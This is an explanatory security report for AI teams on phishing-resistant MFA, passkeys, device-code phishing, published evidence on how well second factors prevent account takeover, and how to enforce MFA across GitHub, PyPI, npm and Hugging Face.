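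Even if the attacker obtained a signature through the fake page, the signed record would contain the fake address, so the real site would reject it. The attacker could not correct the address, because any change to the record makes the signature invalid. This protects the developer even if they never realise that the page is fake.

The other methods fare no better than the app code.

| Second factor | What happens when a fake site relays the login | Does the attacker get in? |
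| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-message code | The user types the code into the fake page, which forwards it | Yes |
| App code | The user types the code into the fake page, which forwards it | Yes |
| Push prompt | The real site sends the prompt, and the user approves because she is trying to log in | Yes |
| Push prompt with number matching | The fake page displays the real site's number, and the user types it into the app | Yes |
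| Passkey, on any device | The fake page gets no signature that the real site will accept | No |

A passkey login relies on the browser reporting the site's address correctly and on the attacker not controlling the real address. Malware on the developer's computer could replace the browser, or steal the session cookie after she logs in. NIST considers it safer to tie the proof to one particular encrypted connection, as US government smart cards do, because that works even against an impostor who has a certificate in the real site's name. For most developers the difference is small, since few phishers can both get such a certificate and redirect the site's visitors.

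### Falling back to a weaker method

Many sites let a user who doesn't have her passkey log in another way. A fake site can therefore show a message that the passkey isn't working and ask for an app code, which it can relay to the real site. Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the guideline, stressed that an organisation's logins resist phishing only if every method it accepts does. A help desk that is easily fooled can also give attackers an easier way in.

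At Authentication Assurance Level 2 (AAL2), the middle of NIST's three levels, sites must require two factors and offer a phishing-resistant option, but users may choose another method. At AAL3, the highest level, every login must be phishing-resistant. A developer who adds a passkey but leaves text-message codes switched on gains some protection, because an unexpected request for a code may make her suspicious, but she still relies on her own vigilance. To get the full benefit, she has to remove the weaker methods, and she should first register a second passkey or security key in case she loses one.

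### Device-code phishing

Passkeys do not stop an attacker who gets the user to approve a login on the genuine site, for example through device-code login. This method exists for equipment on which typing is awkward, such as televisions and printers. The device gets a short code from the account provider and displays it. The user enters the code on the provider's website from a phone or laptop and approves the request, and the provider issues access tokens to the device. Developers often use this method when they log in from a command-line tool.

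In device-code phishing, the attacker starts such a login on their own machine and sends the code to the victim with a pretext for entering it. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes how the victim opens Microsoft's real page, enters the code and approves the login, and Microsoft then sends the tokens to the attacker. The attacker can then open the victim's email, chats and files without a password or any further MFA check.

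A passkey makes no difference because the page is genuine. If Microsoft asks the victim for one, it works as it should, but she then authorises the wrong machine. Often Microsoft doesn't ask, because she is already logged in and only has to pick an account and click a button to authorise it.

Researchers described device code phishing in 2020, and The Hacker News' *6 Reasons Why Device Code Phishing is the Fastest-Growing Threat of 2026* (2026) dates its first use by state-backed hackers to 2024. Criminals took it up in large numbers in 2026, when ready-made kits went on sale. One kit, Kali365, appeared in April, and the FBI said that its subscribers need little technical skill and get AI-written lures and a dashboard for tracking their targets. In *Device code phishing in 2026* (2026), Push Security, which sells in-browser phishing detection, reported 18 such kits and a 37-fold rise in detections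 over the first half of the year. Detections partly depend on how many customers the company has and how well its product works, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But Microsoft was also reporting 10 to 15 new campaigns a day by April, so the increase is probably real.

About 99% of the device-code phishing that Push Security detects targets Microsoft accounts. GitHub and Amazon's cloud service also offer device-code logins, and at GitHub they are a normal way to connect command-line tools, so code repositories could plausibly be attacked next.

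The FBI advises organisations to find out who uses device-code logins, then block them for everyone, with limited exceptions for business processes that need them. This is harder in a company full of developers. The Hacker News noted that large organisations often can't switch the method off without breaking developers' tools, and that blocking it for Microsoft accounts doesn't block it for GitHub or Amazon ones. Stressing the limits of free settings helps sell Push Security's product, which the article promotes, but both points are correct. A developer can protect herself by entering a device code only when she has just started the login herself and the code came from her own screen.

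### The fake OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic events

In late October 2026, Push Security blocked visits to fake event pages that used both relay and device-code phishing. The campaign became public on 5 November. Origo's *Ingyenes ChatGPT Pro előfizetéssel verik át az embereket a csalók* (2026) described one page for an event on using ChatGPT for marketing, which promised three months of ChatGPT Pro, and another for a private SpaceX event, which offered three months of Grok Heavy, a paid AI service, or a SpaceX share. A third page advertised an Anthropic presentation at AWS re:Invent, Amazon's cloud conference.

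Visitors first had to pass a check to prove they were not robots, which made the pages look more trustworthy and hindered automated security scanners. To register, they had to log in with a work account through a Microsoft or Google button. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes what happened next.

The Google button led to a relay of Google's real login page. The attackers ran the relay with a kit called VoidProxy, and it captured the password, the response to the MFA request and the session cookie. A passkey would have stopped this attack, unless the visitor agreed to use a code instead.

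The Microsoft button led to device-code phishing with Kali365. The visitor received a code, entered it on Microsoft's real page and approved the attacker's login. The event page then sent the visitor to a fake Microsoft login page, also run with VoidProxy, to collect the password and session cookie. A passkey would have blocked that last step, but by then the attackers already had tokens for the account.

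Push Security did not know how the attackers distributed the links, and neither news report gives a number of victims, so the campaign is weak evidence of how often such lures succeed. In this one campaign, the attackers chose a different technique for each provider and baited their lures with products that people who work with AI are keen to try.

Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reported a similar phishing campaign from 20 to 22 April, which impersonated Anthropic in messages about recipients' Claude accounts and collected credentials and access tokens. In July, the security company ANY.RUN found fake invitations from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on genuine Zoom event pages, according to TechRadar. Checking the address of such an invitation would not have shown that it was fake.

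### Synced and device-bound passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that created it, either a security key or a protected chip inside a phone or computer. A cloud service, such as the one behind a phone's built-in password manager, copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices. Both protect equally well against fake sites, because each passkey works only with the site it was created for. They differ in how an attacker might obtain the private key.

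NIST accepts synced passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3, which requires a key that software cannot copy out of its hardware. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the latest edition replaced AAL3's requirement for a hardware-based device with one for a non-exportable key, so a suitable chip in a laptop can qualify in place of a separate security key.

Syncing a passkey creates new ways for other people to get it. An attacker could break into the cloud service that stores it, or abuse the service's recovery process to take over the user's account and add a new device. Some services also let users share passkeys with other people, who can misuse them. NIST recommends that the service store only encrypted keys, preferably encrypted with a secret that the provider doesn't know, and require an AAL2 login before adding a device. Employers can use device management to keep staff from sharing passkeys or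 syncing them to unapproved devices.

A device-bound passkey avoids those risks, but a user who loses the device also loses the passkey and needs a spare or a recovery process. Malware on the computer can't copy the passkey, although it may try to use it while the device is connected. A security key that requires a touch for every login makes that harder, because malware can't supply the touch.

Sites can tell syncable passkeys from device-bound ones because a WebAuthn response includes one flag that shows whether a passkey can be synced and another that shows whether it has been. A company can therefore refuse syncable passkeys for its own staff. NIST advises against rejecting members of the public based on the second flag, because that would make logging in harder. It also warns that strictly requiring proof of a device's make and model could push people back to text-message codes, which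 are far easier to phish.

If someone else gets hold of a passkey, the user has to remove it from every site separately. There is no central list on which to cancel it, because each site holds a different public key. Single sign-on makes this quicker because it leaves few passkeys to remove.

A synced passkey is a good choice for a lone researcher who now relies on app codes, if the account that syncs it has a strong login. It blocks the relay attacks that app codes allow, and the researcher can recover it after losing a phone. A company has more reason to issue device-bound keys to people who can read model weights or publish software, so that a thief who takes over an employee's personal cloud account can't use it to log in to either system. In W3C's example of this approach, the employer mails the employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately.

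## How much does multi-factor authentication reduce account takeover?

Most measurements of how well second factors work come from the companies that run login systems, because only they have the records. The best-known result, from Microsoft, is a 99% reduction in the risk of takeover. That figure is an average across all kinds of attacks on business accounts in 2022, and most attacks on accounts are crude. An earlier Google study found that attackers who target a particular victim succeed much more often.

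### Attackers who already have the password

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined whether attackers who had a working password could pass a second check. Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, even if the user has never turned on two-factor authentication. The researchers, from Google and New York University, took logins by known attackers between February and May 2018 and looked up afterwards whether each attacker had passed the check.

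The data cover 300,000 checks that Google showed to automated bots, 50,867 shown to phishers, and 453 shown to attackers who targeted particular people. The table gives the share of checks that attackers failed, with margins of error in percentage points.

| Second proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
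| App code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Two attacks, both failed |

Push prompts did better than text messages, perhaps because the prompt showed the user what kind of device was logging in and from where. Weaker checks stopped few phishers. When Google asked where the user had last logged in, 90% of phishers answered correctly, presumably because their fake pages had collected that information too.

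The wide margin of error on the 100% rate for security keys implies that it rests on only about a dozen phishing attempts. The bot results may also overstate how well the weaker methods work, since some bots only test whether a password works and never try to pass the second check. An attacker who gave up on one check and asked for another was counted as blocked by the first, and phishers did this with 45% of push prompts. Across all the phished accounts, including some that got no second check, Google kept attackers out of 92%.

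### Accounts with and without MFA

The 99% figure comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), whose six authors all worked at Microsoft. They studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022, and had specialists read the logs of a sample to decide whether an attacker had got in.

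The specialists found 1,525 takeovers of accounts with MFA and 15,195 of accounts without it. To estimate the totals, Meyer and colleagues divided each count by the share of cases that they thought the review had covered, about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for the others. That gave roughly 59,000 takeovers with MFA and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts. The reduction in risk is:

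1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

The result depends heavily on the two coverage estimates. The specialists saw ten times as many takeovers without MFA as with it, and dividing by the coverage estimates raised that ratio to about 120. Since the two groups were of similar size, the raw counts alone would suggest a reduction of about 90%. Random error in the coverage estimates is small and barely changes the result. A systematic error could change it a good deal, for example if the review covered one group's accounts differently than assumed.

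Meyer and colleagues also studied 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. They confirmed that attackers had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attacks, so about 113 succeeded. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and app notifications in 0.97%. These results are a better measure than the headline figure of how well MFA protects an account after its password leaks, because they count only accounts that someone attacked.

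### Security keys at Google and Cloudflare

Neither study included enough security keys to measure their effect well. The main evidence for keys comes from two companies that gave them to all their staff.

*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's move of more than 50,000 employees from codes to security keys. Lang and colleagues measured login times, failed logins and support requests, but not takeovers. They wrote that the security benefit is hard to quantify because it shows up only in what did not happen. In 2018, Google told KrebsOnSecurity that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017.

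Google did not publish how many takeovers it had previously had, so its statement does not show the size of the reduction. As a rough comparison, if Google's staff had lost accounts at the rate that Meyer and colleagues estimated in Microsoft's study for business accounts with any kind of MFA, about 24 takeovers would have occurred in those 18 months. Google reported none, but it also had other defences and could count only the takeovers it knew about.

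Security keys prevented account takeover in a phishing attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute on 20 July 2022. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees typed in their passwords.

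The attacker had designed the page to relay app codes as well as passwords, but Cloudflare's staff had no app codes. They all had security keys, which every application required. Cloudflare's logs show that the attacker tried to log in with correct passwords but failed each time at the request for a key. The communications company Twilio disclosed on 8 August that a similar attack on it at around the same time had succeeded.

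Cloudflare's post also advertises its products and credits some of them with part of the success. But a log entry showing a correct password and a missing key is hard to dismiss as marketing. The company also admitted that three of its employees had fallen for the phishing page, which a purely promotional account might have left out. A key would not have stopped the last step of the attack, which nobody at Cloudflare reached. In that step, the page tried to download software that would give the attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

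### How attackers get into accounts now

These measurements date from 2018 and 2022. More recent reports describe what attackers have done since then but do not repeat the experiments.

Guessing passwords is still by far the most common attack on identities. SOCRadar noted that in Microsoft's data for early 2025, more than 97% of identity attacks tried common passwords on many accounts or many passwords on one. Token-stealing malware, relay phishing, fake permission requests and attacks on MFA systems together made up less than 3%. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reported that identity attacks rose by 32% in the first half of that year.

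Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) stated that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. More than 97% of those attacks are password guessing, so a control that stopped only password guessing would block nearly as many.

Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reported that phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Other forms of social engineering (tricking people) fell from 15% to 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. Some of the rise in phishing may therefore come from how Microsoft sorted the cases, but the two categories combined still rose from 22% to 30%.

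The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition, covering November 2024 to October 2025, is the first in 19 years in which stolen credentials were not the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%, down from 22%. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* attributed part of the drop to a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to get information or access.

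Attackers also abuse credentials after they get in. Mike Greene, head of the security company Enzoic, said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* that credential abuse played a part in 39% of the breaches Verizon analyzed. The 13% figure is lower because it counts only breaches in which attackers first got in by abusing credentials.

Attackers also get past MFA. *Attackers exploit trusted credentials in email fraud surge* (Tarre, 2026) reported that email fraud made up 45% of incidents handled by the security firm LevelBlue, as attackers used stolen credentials to bypass MFA. None of these reports compares people who have MFA with people who do not, so they cannot be used to update the 99% figure. They do suggest that the attacks that succeed now are more often the kind that a phishable second factor handles badly.

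### Expected takeovers at a company of 200

A relative reduction says little until it meets an attack rate. The number of takeovers to expect in a year is:

staff × takeovers per person per year without MFA × (1 − reduction)

Microsoft's average gives a low estimate. Attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without MFA in five months, or about 2.4% a year, which would be 4.8 accounts in a company of 200. For a high estimate, if an attacker sent every employee a message like the ones at Cloudflare once a month, and 3 in 76 gave up their passwords each time, the company would lose about 95 passwords a year. Each would open an account if nothing else protected it. The monthly campaign is an assumption, and real staff would probably grow more careful after the first few.

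| Reduction applied | Takeovers a year, low rate | Takeovers a year, high rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No second factor | 4.8 | 95 |
| 76% (text-message codes, targeted attacks, 2018) | 1.2 | 23 |
| 90% (push prompts, targeted attacks, 2018) | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 99.22% (Microsoft's average for MFA, 2022) | 0.04 | 0.7 |

With Microsoft's average reduction of 99.22%, the company can expect one takeover in about 26 years at the low rate. At the high rate, it has about an even chance of at least one takeover in any given year.

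Even that is too optimistic, because the reduction and the attack rate are not independent. Microsoft's average comes largely from attackers who had no way to get a code. The attacker at Cloudflare had built a page to collect codes, so app codes would have protected only the employees who became suspicious partway through. For a company that relies on codes and faces such attacks every month, between 10 and 95 takeovers is a more sensible guess than 0.7. Security keys on every login would have prevented every takeover in the Cloudflare attack.

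### What could make the figures wrong

People who use MFA differ from people who don't, which can bias estimates of its effect. In 2024 only 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Those customers probably also had better passwords and more security staff, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Companies may also put MFA first on the accounts that attackers want most, which would make it look less effective. The study of leaked passwords avoids much of this problem by starting from accounts under attack. Its 98.56% is so close to 99.22% that these differences are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

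Selection bias is a bigger problem for comparisons between methods. Doerfler and colleagues did not randomly assign users to text messages or security keys. Google showed each attacker the strongest check that the account allowed, and people who buy security keys are probably more careful about links than people who never registered a phone.

Several of these studies come from people with a commercial interest in the results. Microsoft sells the login service that Meyer and colleagues studied and makes the app that outperformed text messages. The people who described Google's security keys had designed them. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the logs are private. However, Google and Microsoft both found text messages weaker than app prompts, and we would expect the same order from how the methods are designed.

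A more serious limit for software developers is that the studies count logins and omit session cookies stolen by malware, a threat Lang and colleagues listed. Microsoft's specialists looked at accounts that had shown suspicious activity, so they may have missed an intruder who worked quietly through the victim's own machine. The studies also leave out publishing tokens and API keys, such as those attackers abused in the LiteLLM break-ins.

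The older block rates probably overstate how well codes and prompts stop today's attacks. In 2018, phishers had to build their own relays or buy them in a much smaller market, but criminals can now rent kits that do the relaying.

### What a targeted developer can take from the figures

For an AI developer who expects a patient attacker, the 453 checks in Google's targeted group are a better starting point than the 99% figure. That sample is small and old, and it includes only attacks that Google noticed, so it probably misses the most skilled attackers. The 76% and 90% rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

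These rates are also for a single check, and a patient attacker will try more than once. Some attackers in Google's sample faced as many as nine checks before they got in. Suppose an attacker has the passwords of ten colleagues and tries each account once. If all ten use push prompts that stop 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one account is taken over is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With text-message codes that stop 76%, it is about 94%. This assumes the ten attempts are independent, which is only roughly true.

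The main reason to trust security keys is their design. The data on them are limited to two targeted attacks, about a dozen phishing attempts, three stolen passwords at Cloudflare and one statement from Google. These prove little on their own and are useful mainly because they include no case in which a key failed.

A patient attacker who cannot phish a login will look for another way in. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) summarised a pattern that Microsoft's responders keep seeing, in which an attacker takes over one person's account, uses it to find API keys and other machine credentials, and gains wider access with those. Microsoft (2026) still lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards, alongside strict control of privileged accounts.

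Attackers can most easily get around a strong login by finding an account without one. Suppose that 5 of the 200 people in the example have no MFA and the other 195 get Microsoft's average protection. At the low attack rate, about three-quarters of the company's expected takeovers would involve those five people's accounts if attackers chose targets at random. The share would be higher if a patient attacker looked for accounts without MFA.

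## What does it take to enforce multi-factor authentication across a team?

Enforcing MFA means blocking users who don't have it, rather than just giving them the option to switch it on. Few people switch it on unprompted. In May 2022, only 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users had turned on any kind of 2FA, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022), though both services had offered it for years. Enforcement also has to cover every account, which Microsoft's did not in 2023.

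### The test account that led to Microsoft's email

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team found hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service in its corporate systems. Microsoft (2024) dated the start of the attack to late November 2023, so the hackers may have had access for up to seven weeks.

According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), the attackers got in by guessing common passwords. They limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid a lockout, and routed the attempts through home internet connections to resemble ordinary traffic. One guess opened an old account without MFA in a test environment that Microsoft no longer used for real work.

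The hackers used a test account to take over an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They then created more applications and a new user account to approve them, and gave the applications a role that can open staff mailboxes. They read mailboxes including some of senior leaders, according to TechTarget. Permissions like these keep working even if the attacker loses access to the first account.

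Microsoft wrote that its current policies would have required MFA in such an environment. MFA would probably have stopped the hackers after they guessed the password, but the test application would still have had far more access than it needed.

### Steps in order

The first step is to list every account, because the team may otherwise miss some when it applies the rule. The list should include personal accounts with rights over the team's work, such as a researcher's own PyPI account that can publish the team's package. For each account, the administrator records who owns it, what it gives access to, how its owner logs in and which email address can reset it. After its own systems were breached, Microsoft advised organisations to review applications as well as users, and to look most closely at powerful accounts that nobody recognises or uses.

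The next step is to put as many services as possible behind single sign-on, so that one enforced login protects them all. However, members often keep their personal accounts. Hugging Face's *Single Sign-On (SSO)* describes a basic version that adds a check on top of the normal Hugging Face login, and a managed version, sold only with the most expensive plan, that replaces that login. On GitHub, single sign-on protects the organisation's repositories but not a member's profile, settings or personal projects, so GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication* tells users to enrol in 2FA even if their employer already requires it.

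Each person then needs two security keys, one of them a spare. They should register both with every service on the same day, because people tend to forget the spare.

Once everyone has logged in with a key, the administrator can switch off text messages, codes and push prompts. The administrator also has to disable older login methods that accept a password alone, such as those some old email programs use, and device-code logins that nobody needs.

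On GitHub, an administrator can't limit members to passkeys and security keys. GitHub's *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization* explains how an owner can allow only "secure" methods, but these include authenticator apps, whose codes a fake site can relay. GitHub also doesn't accept a passkey or security key as an account's primary second factor, so users have to keep another method. A team can get closer by requiring single sign-on for its repositories and accepting only keys at the identity provider. An attacker who phishes a member's GitHub login then still has to pass the key check to open the team's code in a browser.

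Shared, service and emergency accounts need separate treatment:

- **Shared logins.** Named accounts should replace them wherever possible, because several people would otherwise have to share the second factor and the logs could not show who did what.
- **Service accounts.** When an organisation starts to require 2FA, GitHub removes any bot that is an outside collaborator without it, which can break automated work that day. GitHub suggests keeping a bot's app-code secret in shared storage. If the bot's password is in the same place, a thief who opens it gets both factors. Bots are safer without a password login, using short-lived machine credentials instead.
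- **Emergency accounts.** A team needs a way in if its identity provider fails or its only administrator is locked out. Two emergency accounts, each with its own keys in a locked place and an alert on every login, are enough for a small team. They need MFA as much as any other account, or an attacker can use them as the Russian hackers used the test account.

Hardware keys can also interfere with automation. OpenAI requires them for its most powerful cybersecurity model, and Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that software can't call the model unattended if every request needs a key, but an attacker can steal the resulting session if only the first request does.

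Some people will need exceptions, such as an engineer who is travelling when the security keys arrive. Each exception should name the person, the weaker method allowed and an end date, which the login system should enforce automatically. GitHub enforced a deadline this way in its own rollout, giving users 45 days to enrol and 7 days' grace before blocking them from the site.

New staff should get their keys before they get access to anything. Until a new account has a key, anyone who has its temporary password can register their own key, so it is best to hand over keys in person.

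When someone leaves, the administrator should remove their access the same day. Disabling their company login blocks new single sign-on logins, but their personal GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI accounts may still have rights over the team's projects, and some sessions and access tokens keep working until someone revokes them. The list from the first step shows what to remove and which personal accounts use a company email address for password resets, so that their owners can change it before the company deletes the mailbox.

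### Recovery is another way to log in

In September 2023, criminals broke into two American casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Caesars told regulators that the intruder had deceived its outside IT support company and then copied the Caesars loyalty programme database. At MGM, the attackers reportedly phoned the help desk posing as an employee. MGM shut down many of its systems and later estimated that the attack had cost it about $100 million in earnings. At the end of August, Okta, which runs login services for many large companies, had warned that callers were persuading help desks to reset all the second factors on administrators' accounts.

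An attacker who calls the help desk posing as an employee can get past any second factor, including security keys. The caller may already have the employee's password or may ask for a new one in the same call. The help desk removes the employee's phone or key from the account, and the attacker registers their own. The attacker then passes every MFA check, and the login looks like the employee's normal login in the logs.

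A 20-person team has no help desk, so a message saying "I've lost my security keys" may go to an administrator. Before resetting the person's access, the administrator should call them on a number the team already has on file, never one given in the message. A second person should approve the reset for anyone who can read model weights or publish software. Staff who have two keys rarely need a reset, so the administrator should be suspicious of any request.

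Package registries have started to add delays to account recovery. In attacks on npm, intruders took over an account, changed its email address, created a new token and published malicious versions. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) says that npm now blocks publishing for 72 hours and alerts the old address when the owner of a widely used package changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. In September, GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) extended the hold to every account after a login with a recovery code, but did not mention email changes.

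People disagree about how long the hold should last. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quoted a commenter who thought three days was too short, because maintainers travel and fall ill, and preferred 30. Others replied that a month-long block would need a way to override it, which npm doesn't have. One suggested measuring how long maintainers take to respond to real attacks and making the hold slightly longer than most of them need. That seems the best way to choose the length, though a hold of any length fails if nobody reads the alert.

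InfoQ also reported that a commenter had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the author's password and reach software used by about 70,000 companies. He said a 72-hour hold would have made no difference. A second factor that doesn't depend on email would have helped, unless he could reset that too. GitHub says it doesn't count an emailed code as a second factor because an attacker with access to the inbox can both reset the password and read the code. PyPI (2025) says it now checks for expired domains.

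Some services let users prove their identity with credentials stored on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* tells users who have lost both their password and their second factor to contact support and verify themselves with, for example, a personal access token or an SSH key, a file developers use to log in to servers. Credential-stealing malware looks for these, so an intruder who has copied them could try to pass as the owner.

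### What the platforms require

GitHub's 2FA requirement covers people whose accounts could do the most harm to others, such as organisation owners, people who publish releases or packages, and contributors to important public projects. A researcher who only writes training code in a private repository may not be in any of those groups, so the team has to set its own rule. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists mandatory 2FA as a feature of its paid plans.

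| Service | What it requires of users | What a team can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 2FA for selected groups of contributors; app codes allowed | Require 2FA for every member and outside collaborator, even on the free plan; bar text messages |
| PyPI | 2FA for everyone who uploads or manages a project; an email check on logins with app codes | Its own rule that publishers use security keys or passkeys |
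| npm | Live 2FA for changes to accounts and access; new users can't choose app codes | Require 2FA to publish each package |
| Hugging Face | Nothing; 2FA is optional and, in instructions from September 2025, uses only app codes | Require 2FA for all members, on Team and Enterprise plans |

npm used to let developers create tokens that skip 2FA, and a thief with one could use it to create more tokens or add a new maintainer. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) ended that in July. These tokens can still publish packages directly, but GitHub aims to stop that in January 2027, after which a maintainer will have to approve each release with 2FA. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) adds passwords, email addresses, recovery codes and 2FA settings to the list of things the tokens can no longer change.

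The large cloud providers introduced their MFA requirements in stages. Amazon began requiring MFA in 2024 for root users, which have full control of a cloud account, and extended the rule to more types of account in 2025. The rule did not cover the ordinary users that a team creates under its root account, so the team has to require MFA for them itself. Microsoft started requiring MFA for Azure's management websites in October 2024 and for its command-line tools a year later, with no exception for emergency accounts. Google announced in November 2024 that it would require MFA for all Google Cloud users by the end of 2025.

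OpenAI lets users log in with a passkey or security key and offers some of them a discount on keys.

### What happened when GitHub, PyPI and npm made it compulsory

GitHub began its 2FA rollout in March 2023. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (GitHub, 2024) reported that nearly 95% of the contributors selected that year enrolled. Among all active contributors, including those not selected, 2FA use rose by 54%. GitHub did not give the resulting share, but if it started from the 2022 figure of 16.5%, a 54% rise would bring it to only about 25%.

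Users who don't enrol in time can't use the website until they do, but their existing tokens keep working because automated systems depend on them. An attacker who has one of these tokens can still use it while the owner is locked out.

Support tickets about 2FA at GitHub fell by a third, although the company had expected an increase. Recovery tickets that needed a lot of staff work fell by 54%. GitHub attributes these drops to its preparation. It asked users to check their settings 28 days after enrolling, which it says helped 25% of them fix a mistake or replace a lost factor. Users also became 47% more likely to set up at least two methods. More than three-quarters of recovery requests now come through a form on the site that collects details and checks for signs of fraud automatically.

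PyPI had a harder time because it relied on a few volunteers. In July 2022 it announced that maintainers of "critical" projects, the most downloaded 1%, would have to use 2FA. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) reports that this covered 3,818 projects and 8,218 accounts. Google paid for 4,000 free security keys. One developer deleted his package and republished it to lose its "critical" status, according to SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back*.

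The main objection to PyPI's 2FA rule was that supply chain security mostly benefits companies, so unpaid volunteers shouldn't have to do the work. Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, replied in a post by PyPI (2023) that individuals are more exposed than companies, because they have no security staff to find and clean up an infection and usually no insurance. He said PyPI was extending the rule to every maintainer because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages a person installs, even a little-used one. Stufft's argument is a good reason for the rule, but volunteers still have to do the work, and PyPI accepted that 2FA takes users' time and leaves more of them locked out.

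PyPI began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) for all users on 1 January 2024, after blog posts, podcasts and emails to people who uploaded without it (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). In the forum thread *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, a maintainer wrote that he had lost his codes when his phone broke, had waited more than three months for help and could not update his projects. He expected such cases to become more common.

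PyPI's experience suggests that an organisation should arrange account recovery before it enforces 2FA. Maria (2026) wrote in *Dispatch from PyPI Land* that the backlog of recovery requests was four months long before she became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024. She and her colleagues resolved 725 requests in the rest of that year and 2,221 in 2025. They now respond in 1.5 days on average. PyPI has more than a million users, so the 2025 figure is about one recovery for every 450 users, though many of those accounts are probably dormant.

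npm started with the maintainers of its 100 most-used packages in February 2022, about 88% of whom had already turned on 2FA by that May. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022) set out the next groups, the top 500 packages and then those with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

The stronger objections came when GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm would accept no new setups for authenticator-app codes and would phase out existing ones. In the discussion *Why is npm getting rid of TOTP as 2FA authentication method?*, a user complained that npm now offered only hardware keys, which far fewer people would be willing to use. The complaint is partly mistaken because phones and laptops can hold passkeys too, but the change may still put off people whose devices don't support passkeys.

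Maintainers of many packages had a more practical complaint about automated publishing. In *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*, Gooding (2025) quoted Samuel Attard of Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, who used app codes to publish all of his more than 50 packages automatically. He supported the change but said it would be "quite annoying for so many people". Wesley Todd, another maintainer, said that npm still had no good way to require 2FA within automated releases. GitHub responded with dates and a phased schedule, and in 2026 it introduced releases that wait for a maintainer to approve them with 2FA.

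GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced a cut in npm login sessions to two hours. npm raised the limit to 12 hours three days later, after users complained, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

None of the three services has published how many accounts were taken over before and after it required 2FA. Their figures show that compulsory 2FA is practical for millions of people, but not how many attacks it prevented.

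### A rollout for a team of 20

Suppose an AI team of 20 people uses GitHub, Hugging Face, one cloud provider, PyPI and npm. Its account list might have 80 entries: 20 company logins, 20 GitHub accounts, 15 Hugging Face accounts, 6 package registry accounts, 3 accounts belonging to outside collaborators, 2 cloud root accounts, 10 service accounts, 2 shared logins and 2 emergency accounts. The hours below are estimates for an administrator who knows these services.

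| Week | Work | Administrator's hours | Hours for the whole team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List accounts, owners and reset addresses; close unused accounts; order keys | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Connect services to single sign-on; set up emergency accounts | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | Hand out keys in person; register both keys on every service that accepts them | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | Move bots and shared logins to better methods; announce the deadline | 8 | 0 |
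| 5 | Block weaker methods; help anyone locked out; rehearse a recovery and a departure | 6 | 5 |

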